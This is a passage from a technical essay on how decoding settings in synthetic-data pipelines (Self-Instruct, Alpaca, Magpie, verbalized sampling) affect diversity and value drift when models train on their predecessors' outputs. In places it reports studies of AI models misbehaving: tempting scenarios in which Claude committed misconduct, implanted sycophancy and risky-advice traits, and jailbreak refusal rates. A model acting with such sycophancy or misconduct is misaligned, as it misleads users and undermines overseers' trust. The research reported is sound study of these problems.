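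The developer then samples an answer to every message from the model's full distribution. About 60 percent of the answers are candid, and a check of the data finds no drift. Drawing ten answers to each prompt wouldn't help, because none of the 100,000 answers would concern the diagnosis. The next model's answer to someone with a dying mother depends on its starting weights and on how it generalizes from advice about careers and relationships. Tests that use prompts from the same generator would miss any change in that answer.

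With the decoding rules reversed, the data include about 200 messages about the diagnosis, each with a greedy answer. If the model leans towards candour on every message and a single token determines whether each answer is candid, all 200 answers are candid.

### Self-Instruct, step by step

The standard recipe for having a model write both prompts and answers comes from Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*. They wanted to use GPT-3's own text to teach it to follow instructions, which the OpenAI model could hardly do.

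They began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and one worked example. To get new instructions, they gave GPT-3 a numbered list of eight existing ones to continue. Six came from the human-written tasks and two from earlier model-written ones. They sampled at temperature 0.7 with p = 0.5, the settings in the example above. They also used a presence penalty of 2, which makes any token already in the new text about seven times less likely relative to unused ones.

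These settings are narrow, but the pipeline had other sources of variety. The eight examples changed from one request to the next, so the most probable continuation changed too. Most of the examples in each list were human-written, which kept the list tied to the original source, although the same 175 human-written tasks were reused repeatedly.

GPT-3 next identified which instructions were classification tasks, meaning tasks with a small set of possible answers. For most other tasks, it wrote an input, if the task needed one, and then the output. This order produced unbalanced data for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore prompted it to list the possible labels first and then write an input for each. This corrected the imbalance without changing the temperature, but it also replaced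 the model's own label frequencies with roughly equal ones. Identifying classification tasks and writing the inputs and outputs both used temperature 0 (greedy decoding), and the writing step added a presence penalty of 1.5.

A filter then admitted a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The filter counters narrow sampling by rejecting near-copies, but it can't add situations that GPT-3 never wrote. It also compares wording, which is a poor guide to moral differences. "Should I tell my mother about her diagnosis?" and "Should I tell my mother about her diagnosis against her wishes?" have an overlap of about 0.84, so the filter would reject whichever came later.

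Another filter matters more for value drift. Wang and colleagues discarded examples of a task that had the same input but different outputs. This makes sense for arithmetic, where at least one of the outputs must be wrong. But if a model had answered the same dilemma candidly and then evasively, the rule would have discarded both answers, even though neither had to be wrong. Even with full sampling of answers, such a pipeline couldn't preserve a 60/40 mixture on a single prompt.

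The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples for about $600. In a sample of 200, 92 percent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 percent of the outputs were correct and acceptable, so greedy decoding did not guarantee quality. Training GPT-3 on the data still raised its score on unseen tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9.

Wang and colleagues computed the training loss only on the outputs, so GPT-3 did not directly learn to write the kinds of instruction that remained in the dataset. If a developer trains on the prompts as well, a situation missing from one round's prompts becomes less likely to appear in the next round's. Wang and colleagues trained for only one round and measured task performance, so their results don't show whether values would drift.

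### Alpaca and Magpie

Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) popularized this approach by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model. The generation code requested 20 tasks at once, each with its instruction, input and output, at a default temperature of 1 with no truncation. The same decoding settings therefore applied to prompts and answers. The model sampled from its full distribution, but each task after the first was conditioned on those already written in the same passage, so the prompts and answers were not sampled independently.

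*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses no seed tasks. It gives Llama-3-Instruct, a Meta chat model, the marker that opens the user's turn and nothing after it, and the model writes a plausible user message. *Magpie* then feeds that message back as a prompt and collects the answer.

| Pipeline | Decoding of prompts | Decoding of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | T = 0.7, p = 0.5 | Greedy, with a presence penalty |
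| Alpaca (defaults) | T = 1, no truncation | T = 1, no truncation |
| Magpie | T = 1.0 to 1.25, p = 0.99 to 1 | Greedy |

The Magpie team deliberately varied the decoding settings for prompts. Higher temperature and top-p made the prompts much more varied and somewhat harder, but slightly lowered their quality. For the answers, the team chose greedy decoding on the intuition that the most probable word is more likely to come from the model's training data. This argument is reasonable for facts but weaker for advice, because the less common of two good answers may also come from the training data. Greedy decoding would still drop it, even with varied prompts.

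Xu, Jiang and colleagues compared Magpie and Self-Instruct on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100,000 examples from each. A GPT judge estimated that people would prefer the Magpie-trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 21.3 percent of the time, compared with 5.2 percent for the Self-Instruct version. The researchers found that the seed tasks had constrained the format of the Self-Instruct prompts. Both the method and the decoding settings differed, so the comparison can't show how much the temperature contributed.

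Some situations remained very rare even when prompts were sampled at high temperature. In one Magpie data set of three million conversations, a safety classifier flagged about 60 (0.002 percent) as unsafe and related to suicide or self-harm. At that rate, a random training set of 300,000 conversations would contain about six. Careful answers to people in distress may be more common, because this count includes only conversations the classifier labeled unsafe.

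A model trained on 300,000 filtered Magpie conversations refused 80 percent of attempts to trick it into harmful answers, compared with 93 percent for Meta's official chat model. The small number of harmful prompts in the data could explain part of the gap, but so could Meta's much larger data set and additional preference training. The filter may also have contributed, because it used reward scores, and Xu, Jiang and colleagues say filtering by these scores can remove "repetitions or refusals" as low-quality answers. The filter can therefore remove refusals that the prompt and decoding rule produced.

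### Asking for variety instead of raising the temperature

Raising the temperature adds only limited variety when the model's probabilities are already concentrated. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers and role labels in chat templates made answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high temperatures. *PRISM* (2026) attributes some lost variety to post-training data and learned weights, whose effects a decoding rule can't undo.

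Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this concentration to the people who rate answers. They model the reward as an answer's real usefulness plus α times its log-probability under the base model, the model before any chat training. If α is positive, raters favour typical text. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for leaving the base model then gives, among equally useful answers,

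new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β).

This is the sharpening of whole texts discussed earlier, which can favour one stock answer over many varied ones. A test of the premise used 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model.

Their remedy is a prompt that asks for five responses, each with a numerical probability, drawn from the full distribution or only from its tails. They reason that a sharpened model returns its most likely joke when asked for one, but a typical distribution of jokes, which is much more varied, when asked for a distribution.

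In creative writing, verbalized sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one text. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the variety score for poems was 45.4 percent before post-training. After preference training, it was 10.8 percent with an ordinary prompt and about 30 percent with verbalized sampling. The advantage persisted at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on the two models tested, so developers can combine verbalized sampling with temperature adjustment.

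One experiment nearly isolates the choice of prompts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition mathematics questions under different prompting methods. Qwen3-32B wrote all the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned three small models on each set.

| How the questions were requested | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 32.8% |
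| One at a time | 30.6% |
| Five in a list | 34.3% |
| Five with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five with probabilities, over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on questions requested one at a time left the models worse than no training. Requesting a list of questions, without probabilities, recovered a good part of the difference. In a separate test, people rated the variety of jokes at 2.93 out of 4 for lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of them within 100 answers when asked for all of them, and 87.2 percent when also asked for probabilities. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the probabilities helped slightly. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for several items at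 once.

For prompts, a developer mainly wants coverage, so either method is useful. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) applies the idea to prompts by having the model estimate how likely another model is to produce each proposal, then discarding any proposal rated above 10 percent. An earlier method, in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), extends Self-Instruct by generating topics first and then adversarial instructions for each one.

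How often each answer appears in the data also matters, and a plain list gives every answer equal weight. Verbalized sampling could in principle keep the right proportions if the developer drew answers according to the stated probabilities. When asked to name US states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities fairly close to the states' frequencies in a large web corpus. But *Dynamic Context Evolution* notes that such estimates aren't calibrated in absolute terms. Web frequencies may also be the wrong target. If the base model was candid 20 percent of the time and later training raised this to 60 percent, a method that recovers the base model's distribution would pull the data back towards 20 percent.

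Well-established refusals seem to withstand verbalized sampling. Across six models and 353 harmful prompts, the refusal rate was 98.2 percent with ordinary prompts and 97.5 percent with verbalized sampling. The test measured the models only while they were being prompted, and a model trained on the resulting answers could behave differently.

### What developers disclose about data on values

Some developers now use a process outside the model to choose the situations. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes drawing a simulated user's age, region and personality scores from fixed distributions, then having the model write a person to match. Ages cluster between 25 and 35, with a minimum of 18. These distributions show that the method creates no children and probably few old people, which a temperature setting would not reveal.

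*BiasGRPO* (2026) used three companies' models to write prompts about social bias in 11 areas, such as disability. Its synthetic text, which included both prompts and answers, scored 126.7 on an estimate of the number of distinct meanings, compared with 174.1 for human-written online comments. The paper treats this as evidence of broad coverage. But the score can't show which situations account for the missing variety, and the comments are a different kind of text.

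Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, and requires other training to be consistent with it. Several answers to a dilemma may be consistent with the constitution, so the training data still determine which one Claude usually gives.

To generate documents about the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues have Claude list about a hundred document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand subtypes. Claude then writes several documents for each subtype within one context, so that it can avoid repeating itself. A new instance rewrites each document, and a last step scores it for consistency with the constitution. The instructions also ban common names, including Chen, Sarah and Emily. The ban suggests that the models kept using the same few names, and similar repetition in the plots of dilemmas would be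 harder to spot.

Developers can use this kind of branching to change how often each situation appears. If the developer in the first example had asked for equal numbers of messages on all five topics, 2,000 of the 10,000 would have concerned the diagnosis instead of 200. The decoding settings matter most at the top of the tree, where the model lists the types, because if it omits a type there, all of that type's subtypes will be missing too. Narrow decoding at the bottom only makes the documents within a subtype more alike.

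Kutasov and colleagues also found large effects from both prompts and answers. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, keeping only transcripts where it had resisted. Misconduct in similar tests fell from 22 to 15 percent. When they generated the answers with an added instruction about ethical conduct, then removed the instruction before training, misconduct fell to about 3 percent. All the answers in both data sets showed the right behaviour, so counting good and bad conduct would not have distinguished the sets. The answers in the second set more often included reasoning about why the misconduct was wrong.

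Changing the situations also helped. Three million tokens of advice to users facing their own dilemmas worked as well on these tests as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and did better on a broader audit. Within the advice data, revising the prompts mattered far less than the final rewrite of the answers, described earlier. Without the prompt revision, misconduct was 2 percent instead of about 1 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

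The post gives no temperature or top-p for any of these steps. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the variety came from the branching and how much from sampling, or whether repeated answers to one dilemma would have differed. They also can't separate the effect of decoding on the first drafts from the effect of the rewriting. The rewriting probably affects average conduct more than any ordinary change in temperature would, because misconduct rose sharply without it. The missing settings matter more for rare dilemmas, which narrow sampling at the top of the tree could exclude before any rewriting began.

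Publishing the decoding settings would answer only part of this question, because the same temperature can raise or lower candour depending on how the model spreads its probabilities. The training data are more informative. Maiya and colleagues wrote several prompts by hand for each statement in a persona's constitution, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to generate more from those examples, and released all their training data. Anyone can check which situations the data cover and how the model responds in each.

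## Measuring lost variety and comparing six decoding rules

Few people will read a training set of 100,000 answers, so researchers summarise its variety in a few numbers. These measures often give conflicting results, because a data set can lose one kind of variety and keep another. A single answer may repeat itself, the answers to one prompt may be alike even though none repeats itself, or a model may give much the same answer to very different prompts.

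Consider again the model that is candid 90 percent of the time about flawed accounts and 30 percent of the time about lifelong dreams. If p is its rate on a given prompt and p̄ is the average over prompts, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The left side measures how mixed the whole data set is. The average on the right measures how mixed the answers to a single prompt are, and the variance measures how much the prompts differ. With equal numbers of each prompt, the equation for this model is 0.24 = 0.15 + 0.09. Greedy decoding changes the two rates to 100 and 0 percent, which gives 0.25 = 0 + 0.25. The whole data set is now slightly more mixed, although each prompt gets only one kind of answer. A developer who collects one answer per prompt can calculate only the left side, and would miss the loss of variety within each prompt.

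### What the measures count

The simplest measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number. "The plan is good, the plan is brave" has seven two-word sequences, five of them different, so its distinct-2 is 71 percent. Longer texts score lower because they reuse common phrases, so comparisons need texts of equal length. The score can describe one text or a whole collection, and papers don't always make clear which.

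Self-BLEU scores each text against all the others using BLEU, the overlap score from machine translation, and averages the results, so a high value means little variety. Both measures depend only on wording, so "You should tell your investors" and "You should not tell your investors" count as nearly the same text, while two paraphrases of one evasive answer can count as quite different.

Entropy is calculated from probabilities instead of words, as the average of −log p over the possible outcomes. Raising e to the entropy gives the branching factor, which is the number of equally likely choices that would have the same entropy. A 60/40 split between candid and evasive answers and a 40/60 split both have a branching factor of 1.96, so candour could fall by 20 percentage points without changing the entropy. Researchers usually calculate entropy for each token, and most token choices concern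 phrasing.

Success within k attempts is the chance that at least one of k answers passes a test. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the other half, while another solves every problem half the time. Both succeed on 50 percent of single attempts, but within five attempts the first still solves 50 percent and the second solves 97 percent. The measure is therefore good at detecting useful variety between answers to one prompt, provided a test exists, but poor at detecting a decline in something common. If the share of candid answers fell from 60 to 37 percent, the chance of at least one candid answer in five would fall only from 99 to 90 percent.

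MAUVE compares a collection of model-written texts with a collection of human ones. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, describe two errors that it combines: the model may write things that people wouldn't, and it may fail to write things that people would. In practice, a language model turns every text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and an algorithm sorts these into groups. That gives one distribution over groups for people, P, and one for the model, Q. For each λ between 0 and 1, MAUVE forms the mixture

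R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

and measures how far P and Q each are from R, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Comparing P directly with Q could give an infinite result if one of them never used some group, and the mixture avoids this. Varying λ traces a curve of trade-offs between the two errors. After rescaling, the area under the curve is the score, which is 1 (or 100 percent) when the distributions match.

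MAUVE measures distance from human text, so a collection can score badly because it is too uniform or because it is varied nonsense. The score also depends on how the texts are grouped. If candid and evasive advice about business plans falls into the same group, the balance between them doesn't affect the score. More groups would separate finer differences but require more texts. Pillutla and colleagues prove an error bound for a closely related score, in which one term grows with the number of groups and another shrinks.

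### An early experiment with three tasks

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) were among the first to track several of these measures through repeated training. They trained six models in succession, each starting from the original weights of OPT-350M, a small Meta model. They trained the first on human text and each later one on the previous model's output, repeating the process separately for news summaries, scientific abstracts and short stories.

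They measured variety of meaning and of sentence structure, in addition to distinct-n and Self-BLEU. For meaning, they converted sentences to lists of numbers and averaged the distances between the lists. For structure, they used a parser to turn each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations and averaged the distances between the trees. The table gives each score, in percent, for human text and for the first and sixth models.

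| Task | Decoding | Distinct-3 | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | T = 0.3, p = 0.1 | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.2 → 1.7 → 0.8 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | T = 0.5, p = 0.5 | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.5 → 3.8 → 4.1 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | T = 0.7, p = 0.9 | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.8 → 4.2 → 2.0 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Much of the variety had already been lost in the first model, before any model trained on model-written text. A narrow decoding rule alone could explain a good part of this early loss.

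Guo, Shang and colleagues conclude that variety declines fastest in the most creative task, story writing. Their results support this for sentence structure but not for distinct-3, which fell between the first and sixth models by about 19 points for summaries and for abstracts, and by less than 6 for stories. The stories also had the loosest decoding rule. The summaries used nucleus sampling with p = 0.1, which keeps only the top token whenever that token has at least a 10 percent chance, so their decoding was close to greedy. Because the task and the decoding rule changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

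The study's design nearly guarantees some of the stability in the variety of meaning. Each model wrote about thousands of different articles, papers and story ideas, so its outputs differed in meaning because of the prompts. A model that could produce only one idea per prompt could score as well as one that could produce twenty.

In further runs on stories, the researchers discarded the 20% of each round's texts that a grammar classifier rated lowest. Variety then declined faster, which makes sense if the classifier rates ordinary sentences higher than inventive ones. Adding a fresh 10% of the human data each round slowed the decline only slightly.

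### Six rules on the same task

A fair comparison of decoding rules uses the same task for each. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) did this in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, using two small models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Hugging Face's later SmolLM2 (360 million). They split the Wikipedia articles in the WikiText-2 data set into 512-token passages. The first 256 tokens were the prompt, and the model wrote the other 256.

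In round 0, the model trained on the human passages. Each of rounds 1 to 9 started again from the original weights and trained the model for one pass on continuations by the previous round's model. The prompts were still human-written, but the loss counted only the continuations, so in these rounds the model learned to write only from model-generated text. The experiment ran this loop with greedy decoding, five-way beam search, full sampling, a temperature of 0.9, top-k with k = 50, and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95.

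Their diversity score concerns repetition within a single text. As printed, the formula multiplies together 1 − (unique sequences/total sequences) for lengths of two, three and four. That appears to be inverted, since a text with no repetition would score zero, whereas the paper treats high scores as varied and gives human text 88.8 percent. The sensible version is

D = (unique/total for n = 2) × (unique/total for n = 3) × (unique/total for n = 4).

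If 80 percent of a text's two-word sequences, 90 percent of its three-word sequences and 95 percent of its four-word sequences are unique, D is 68 percent.

The table shows the state after round 9. Reading ease is a standard measure based on word and sentence length, and higher scores mean simpler text.

| Decoding rule | Diversity, SmolLM2 | Reading ease, SmolLM2 | MAUVE, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
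| Greedy | 2.2 | 47.0 | 1.0 |
| Beam search | 2.2 | 45.9 | 1.3 |
| Full sampling | 90.7 | 47.6 | 7.2 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 24.8 | 64.1 | 22.7 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 56.8 | 63.2 | 70.0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 44.3 | 64.2 | below 70 |
| Human text | 88.8 | 50.3 | 100 |

Greedy decoding and beam search did worst. Their texts were already very repetitive in round 0, with diversity below 20 percent, and training on them made the models much worse at predicting real articles. GPT-2's perplexity on human text rose from about 29 to 83 under greedy decoding and to 78 under beam search.

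For SmolLM2, full sampling was clearly the best rule. Diversity was 90.7 percent before and after the loop, and perplexity rose only from 14.0 to 15.4, while it reached 19.9 under top-k and 24.9 at temperature 0.9. The other version of the paper gives slightly different SmolLM2 figures, but the pattern is the same. In that version, perplexity rose from 13.4 to 90.2 under greedy decoding and to 14.8 under full sampling, while diversity fell from 83.0 to 24.4 percent at temperature 0.9 and from 87.4 to 47.4 percent under nucleus sampling.

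The compounding formula for temperature may explain why a temperature as mild as 0.9 caused more repetition than truncation at 50 tokens. By round 9, the developer has applied the temperature ten times, nine times to write training data and once to write the final texts. If every model copied its data exactly, this would equal a single temperature of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Truncation doesn't change the ratios among the surviving tokens, so it doesn't sharpen a choice between two likely words in this way.

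SmolLM2's repetition was mostly within individual texts. At temperature 0.9, its diversity score fell by about 58 points, but Self-BLEU rose only from 51 to 58, so different continuations were still nearly as distinct from each other as at the start. A developer who looked only at Self-BLEU would have missed most of this repetition. Neither score measures variety between answers to the same prompt, because each model wrote just one continuation per prompt. The experiment therefore can't show whether a 60/40 mixture of answers to a given prompt would have persisted.

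### How full sampling can damage a weak model

Full sampling had the opposite effect on GPT-2. Diversity rose from 94.9 to 99.8 percent, and Self-BLEU fell from 24 to 7, far below the human level of 43. By both measures the text was more varied than human writing. But MAUVE fell from 90.2 to 7.2, the reading-ease score dropped from 41 to −10, and perplexity on human text doubled to 58.6, the worst result among the four rules that involve chance. GPT-2 was producing long passages that seldom repeated a phrase because they were incoherent.

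Improbable errors could build up from one model to the next. If a model assigns 1 percent of its probability at each step to tokens that make no sense in context, only 8 percent of its 256-token continuations avoid all such tokens. For a better model that assigns them 0.1 percent, 77 percent do. The next model learns these errors as ordinary text. Full sampling adds no bias of its own, so a perfect learner would keep the error rate at 1 percent on average. But if imperfect training adds another percentage point each round, the rate reaches 10 percent by round 9. Truncation removes many of these tokens before the next model can learn from them, which would explain why GPT-2 stayed closest to human text under top-k.

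One measurement by Drayson and colleagues fits this account, though they did not test it directly. In runs that kept some human data, they used the round 0 model to measure how predictable the later texts were. Under top-k, the texts became more predictable and varied less in predictability. The opposite happened under full sampling.

Full sampling was the safest of these rules for one model and nearly the most damaging for the other. The two models differ in size, design and pretraining data, so it's unclear from this comparison which difference mattered. A developer considering full sampling should at least check how often the model writes nonsense at temperature 1, since a diversity score won't show this.

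### Favouring text that looks human

Most of the paper concerns a remedy for training data that mixes human and model-written text without labels. Drayson and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a human wrote a passage, then drew the training set at random, weighting each passage by that probability raised to a power of about 7.5. A passage rated 90 percent likely to be human gets roughly 21 times the weight of one rated 60 percent. No passage could appear more than ten times.

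One setting combined a sample of the human data with samples of new and older model-written text. Under full sampling, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.3 to 31.8 when it trained on all the text without weights, but only to 29.7 with them. MAUVE ended at 76 without the weights and 88 with them. When human and model-written text were equally common, weighted training beat training on the human text alone, so some of the synthetic passages were evidently useful.

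The method pulls a model towards human writing, which does not always reflect the values a developer wants. Developers deliberately use models to write careful refusals and constitution-based advice. This text may well be recognizable as model-written, so a classifier of this kind could give it very little weight.

### Larger models and different kinds of text

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, asked which human data degrade least in such a loop. Each round, they picked one of four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters at random and trained it afresh on data drawn from a growing pool of human-written and model-written text. They divided tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs into 800 clusters and ran the loop twice on each cluster, for 20 rounds each time. Models wrote an eighth of the new text in one run and a quarter in the other.

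Clusters with more varied wording, as measured by Self-BLEU, tended to lose more quality and more variety of meaning. Clusters with more varied meaning tended to keep their quality better. These are correlations across clusters, so something else about the clusters could be responsible. Still, the two kinds of variety predicted opposite outcomes for quality, which is a good reason not to use one as a proxy for the other.

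When they trained models on all three sources together, the effects mostly stayed within each source. Of 21 statistically significant links between a property of the human data and a later change, only three were between different sources. If the same is true of conversations, a good variety score on programming questions would be little evidence of variety in advice to frightened or grieving users.

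Variety does not always shrink in larger models. In the Apple experiment on self-distillation for code, a 30-billion-parameter model became much more likely to succeed within five attempts, which suggests that it kept a variety of approaches. But that experiment ran for a single round with settings tuned for programming, whereas the small models were trained on unselected prose for several rounds. Nobody has run the six-rule comparison on a model of that size.

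### Can variety stand in for values?

Variety is easier to measure than values, which require someone to decide what counts as candour or cruelty, so it would be convenient to measure variety instead. The two are firmly linked in one direction, because answers that differ in candour must also differ in wording. If a model is candid on a prompt with probability p, two independent answers differ in candour with probability 2p(1 − p), so at least that share of pairs must have different texts. For a model that is candid 60 percent of the time, the share is 48 percent. If only 10 percent of pairs have different texts, the model must be candid either less than about 5 percent of the time or more than about 95 percent.

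A severe loss of variety among answers to one prompt therefore always removes minority responses. Long answers almost never match word for word, so a developer can apply the same rule to groups of similar answers, as long as each group contains only one kind of conduct.

Minority responses can matter a great deal. Vanmassenhove argues that rare forms carry precision and social meaning, and that models discard them without distinguishing them from noise. In a test with tweets by US senators, Kovač and colleagues found that the shares of extreme left-wing and extreme right-wing tweets shrank over the rounds, while the share of neutral tweets grew and the shares of moderate tweets on either side stayed about the same. This changes the opinions that the model expresses, even if some readers would welcome it, and averaging left and right could conceal the change.

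The link doesn't work in the other direction, because a model's output can be highly varied at any behaviour rate. A model with a thousand candid wordings and a thousand evasive ones can go from 60% candid answers to 20% and still write a different text every time. In Roe and colleagues' preference-training runs on real models, a trait grew while the branching factor rose.

Proskurina and colleagues' biography experiment is an especially good test because they chose the decoding rule partly for its variety. Before starting the loop, they compared four temperatures. The model's vocabulary was less varied than that of the human biographies at 0.3 and 0.6, about as varied at 0.9, and more varied at 1.2. They used 0.9, and the accuracy gap between men and women still widened. Average variety also hid differences between groups, since the vocabulary of men's and women's biographies differed most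 for nurses, rappers and software engineers.

Even measures of the same bias can move in opposite directions. Under continual training in that experiment, the score on one test of gender stereotypes roughly doubled, from 0.51 to 1.02. Another measure, the share of sentence pairs in which the model assigned the stereotyped version a higher probability, rose from 57.8 to 61.3 percent in the first round but ended at 55.6 percent.

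Text can also become repetitive without any change in conduct, as when the 60/40 model keeps its rate but has only one stock answer of each kind. The repeated content can be harmless. Many real abstracts end with a link to code or data, and after a few rounds the models in Guo, Shang and colleagues' study were adding one invented link after another to the abstracts they generated. Conduct can even seem to improve as text becomes more repetitive, as in the beam-search loop, where toxicity fell while strings of quotation marks multiplied.

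A developer who cares about values has to measure conduct and variety on the same prompts, with several answers to each. Twenty answers to each of 100 dilemmas would make 2,000 answers. The estimated rate of candour on any one dilemma would be imprecise, with a standard error of about 11 points if the true rate were 60 percent. But at that rate, the model would give twenty candid answers in a row only about once in 27,000 tries, so a prompt that had lost its minority response would be easy to spot.

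## Experiments that track traits and opinions across rounds

Roe and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether a model's character changes when models train on their predecessors' answers. They called the result "mostly idempotent", meaning that repeating the process had little further effect. Other studies found that political slant and gender bias grew, and the decoding rule is one of several possible reasons for the difference.

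### Seven implanted traits

The seven traits were a mystical tone called "bliss" and a superstitious optimism called "lucky", both mentioned earlier, plus hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, misalignment (here, a habit of giving risky advice) and pessimism about the shares of the chip maker NVIDIA. Roe and colleagues instilled each trait by fine-tuning an ordinary model on a few examples written by a language model. The resulting seed model wrote the data for the first round.

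In the supervised runs, each model answered questions about everyday dilemmas and the next model trained on the answers. In the document runs, each model continued a neutral opening, such as a headline about a science competition, and the next model trained on the resulting documents. Both kinds of run normally restarted from the original weights every round. A third set used direct preference optimization (DPO).

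GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated the answers to 12 test questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. One of the sycophancy questions comes from a person thinking of quitting a job with no savings. A run counted as amplification if its score in the fourth round or any later one was at least 15 points above the seed model's. This threshold keeps noise in the ratings from being counted as amplification, but it also excludes slow drift that stays below 15 points, such as a lasting rise of ten. A run whose seed model scored above 85 could never qualify.

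In the supervised runs, most traits held steady or faded. The trait grew in only 12 of the 270 document runs: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism (which the judge scored as general caution) and two for misalignment. In the clearest examples, each round had 30 documents, and when the number was raised to 50, the trait held steady or faded instead.

With so little data, a trait can change a lot by chance. If the 60/40 model trained on 30 of its own answers per round and copied their frequencies exactly, its rate of candour would have a standard deviation of 17 points by the fourth round. Roughly a fifth of such runs would then be 15 points or more above where they started. With 250 answers per round the standard deviation would be 6 points, and with 1,000 it would be 3. The comparison is rough, because a judge's score isn't a simple count of candid answers and restarts pull a planted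 trait down. Still, chance would explain why growth was most common in the smallest data sets.

### Rerunning the cases that grew

Roe and colleagues then repeated supervised configurations in which traits had grown. In half of the reruns they kept the seed model and changed only the random seeds of the later rounds. In the other half they also retrained the seed model.

| Trait | Amplified with the same seed model | Amplified with a retrained seed model |
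|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restart | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continual | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 (25.3%) | 1 of 170 (0.6%) |

Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 successes in the middle column. Without it, the success rate falls from 25.3 to 6.4 percent, about what we would expect if most of the original cases had been due to chance. But the original models scored only about 2 and 4.5 on hopelessness, so every restart pulled the trait strongly downwards, and it still grew in two thirds of the reruns. Something in those seed models' answers evidently favoured it.

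The 0.6 percent figure mostly reflects how unreliable the planting was, and it is little evidence of what happens to a trait once a model has it. Roe and colleagues had chosen the smallest number of seed examples that would plant a trait at a given strength, and for hopelessness a few examples made a large difference. Fourteen examples took the seed model past a score of 5, 16 took it past 40, and 18 took it past 80. When the model was retrained with a new random seed, it often failed to acquire the trait at all, so there was nothing to amplify.

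### Why preference training compounds

Continual DPO was the exception, with lucky and bliss growing strongly across many settings, misanthropy growing moderately, and misalignment hardly growing at all. The method's arithmetic explains most of this, including why restarts made such a difference.

For each prompt, DPO takes a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ and minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] ),

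where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model from which the round started, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the method resists change. This is a logistic regression. For any two answers, the fitted difference has to equal the log-odds that one of them was the chosen answer. If P(y) is the frequency of y among chosen answers and Q(y) its frequency among rejected ones, a perfect fit gives

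π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (P(y)/Q(y))^(1/β).

The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Let d be the gap between their log-odds of candour, and suppose that one token decides whether an answer is candid. If both models sample at temperature T, and training achieves a share s of the full adjustment, then each round changes the gap as follows:

continual training: d′ = (1 + g) d

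restart training: d′ = g d

with g = s/(βT).

Under continual training, the gap grows for any positive g. Under restart training, it grows only if one round of training from the original weights reproduces more than the whole gap. For example, if the original model is candid 20 percent of the time, the seed model is candid 60 percent of the time, and g = 0.25, continual training raises candour to 70 percent after one round and 98 percent after five. With restarts, candour falls to 28 percent after one round and 22 percent after two.

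Roe and colleagues trained on only 40 to 160 pairs per round, in a single pass, so a small g is plausible. The one exception they found under restarts combined a constant learning rate with a large data set. Its scores rose a little and stopped rising after the second round, as they would if g were close to one. Continual training alone wasn't enough to cause growth either, since a continual version of the document runs, which had no rejected answers, produced no clear amplification.

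They sampled both the chosen and the rejected answers at a temperature of 0.8. In the formula, this exaggerates the difference between the two models and makes g a quarter larger than sampling at a temperature of 1 would. In supervised training, the lower temperature would instead favour the majority answer. With greedy decoding, the chosen and rejected texts would be identical on any prompt where both models had the same most probable answer, so the model would learn nothing from the pair. The paper doesn't compare decoding rules or give a sampling temperature for the supervised runs, so these predictions are untested.

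### The trade-off with coherence

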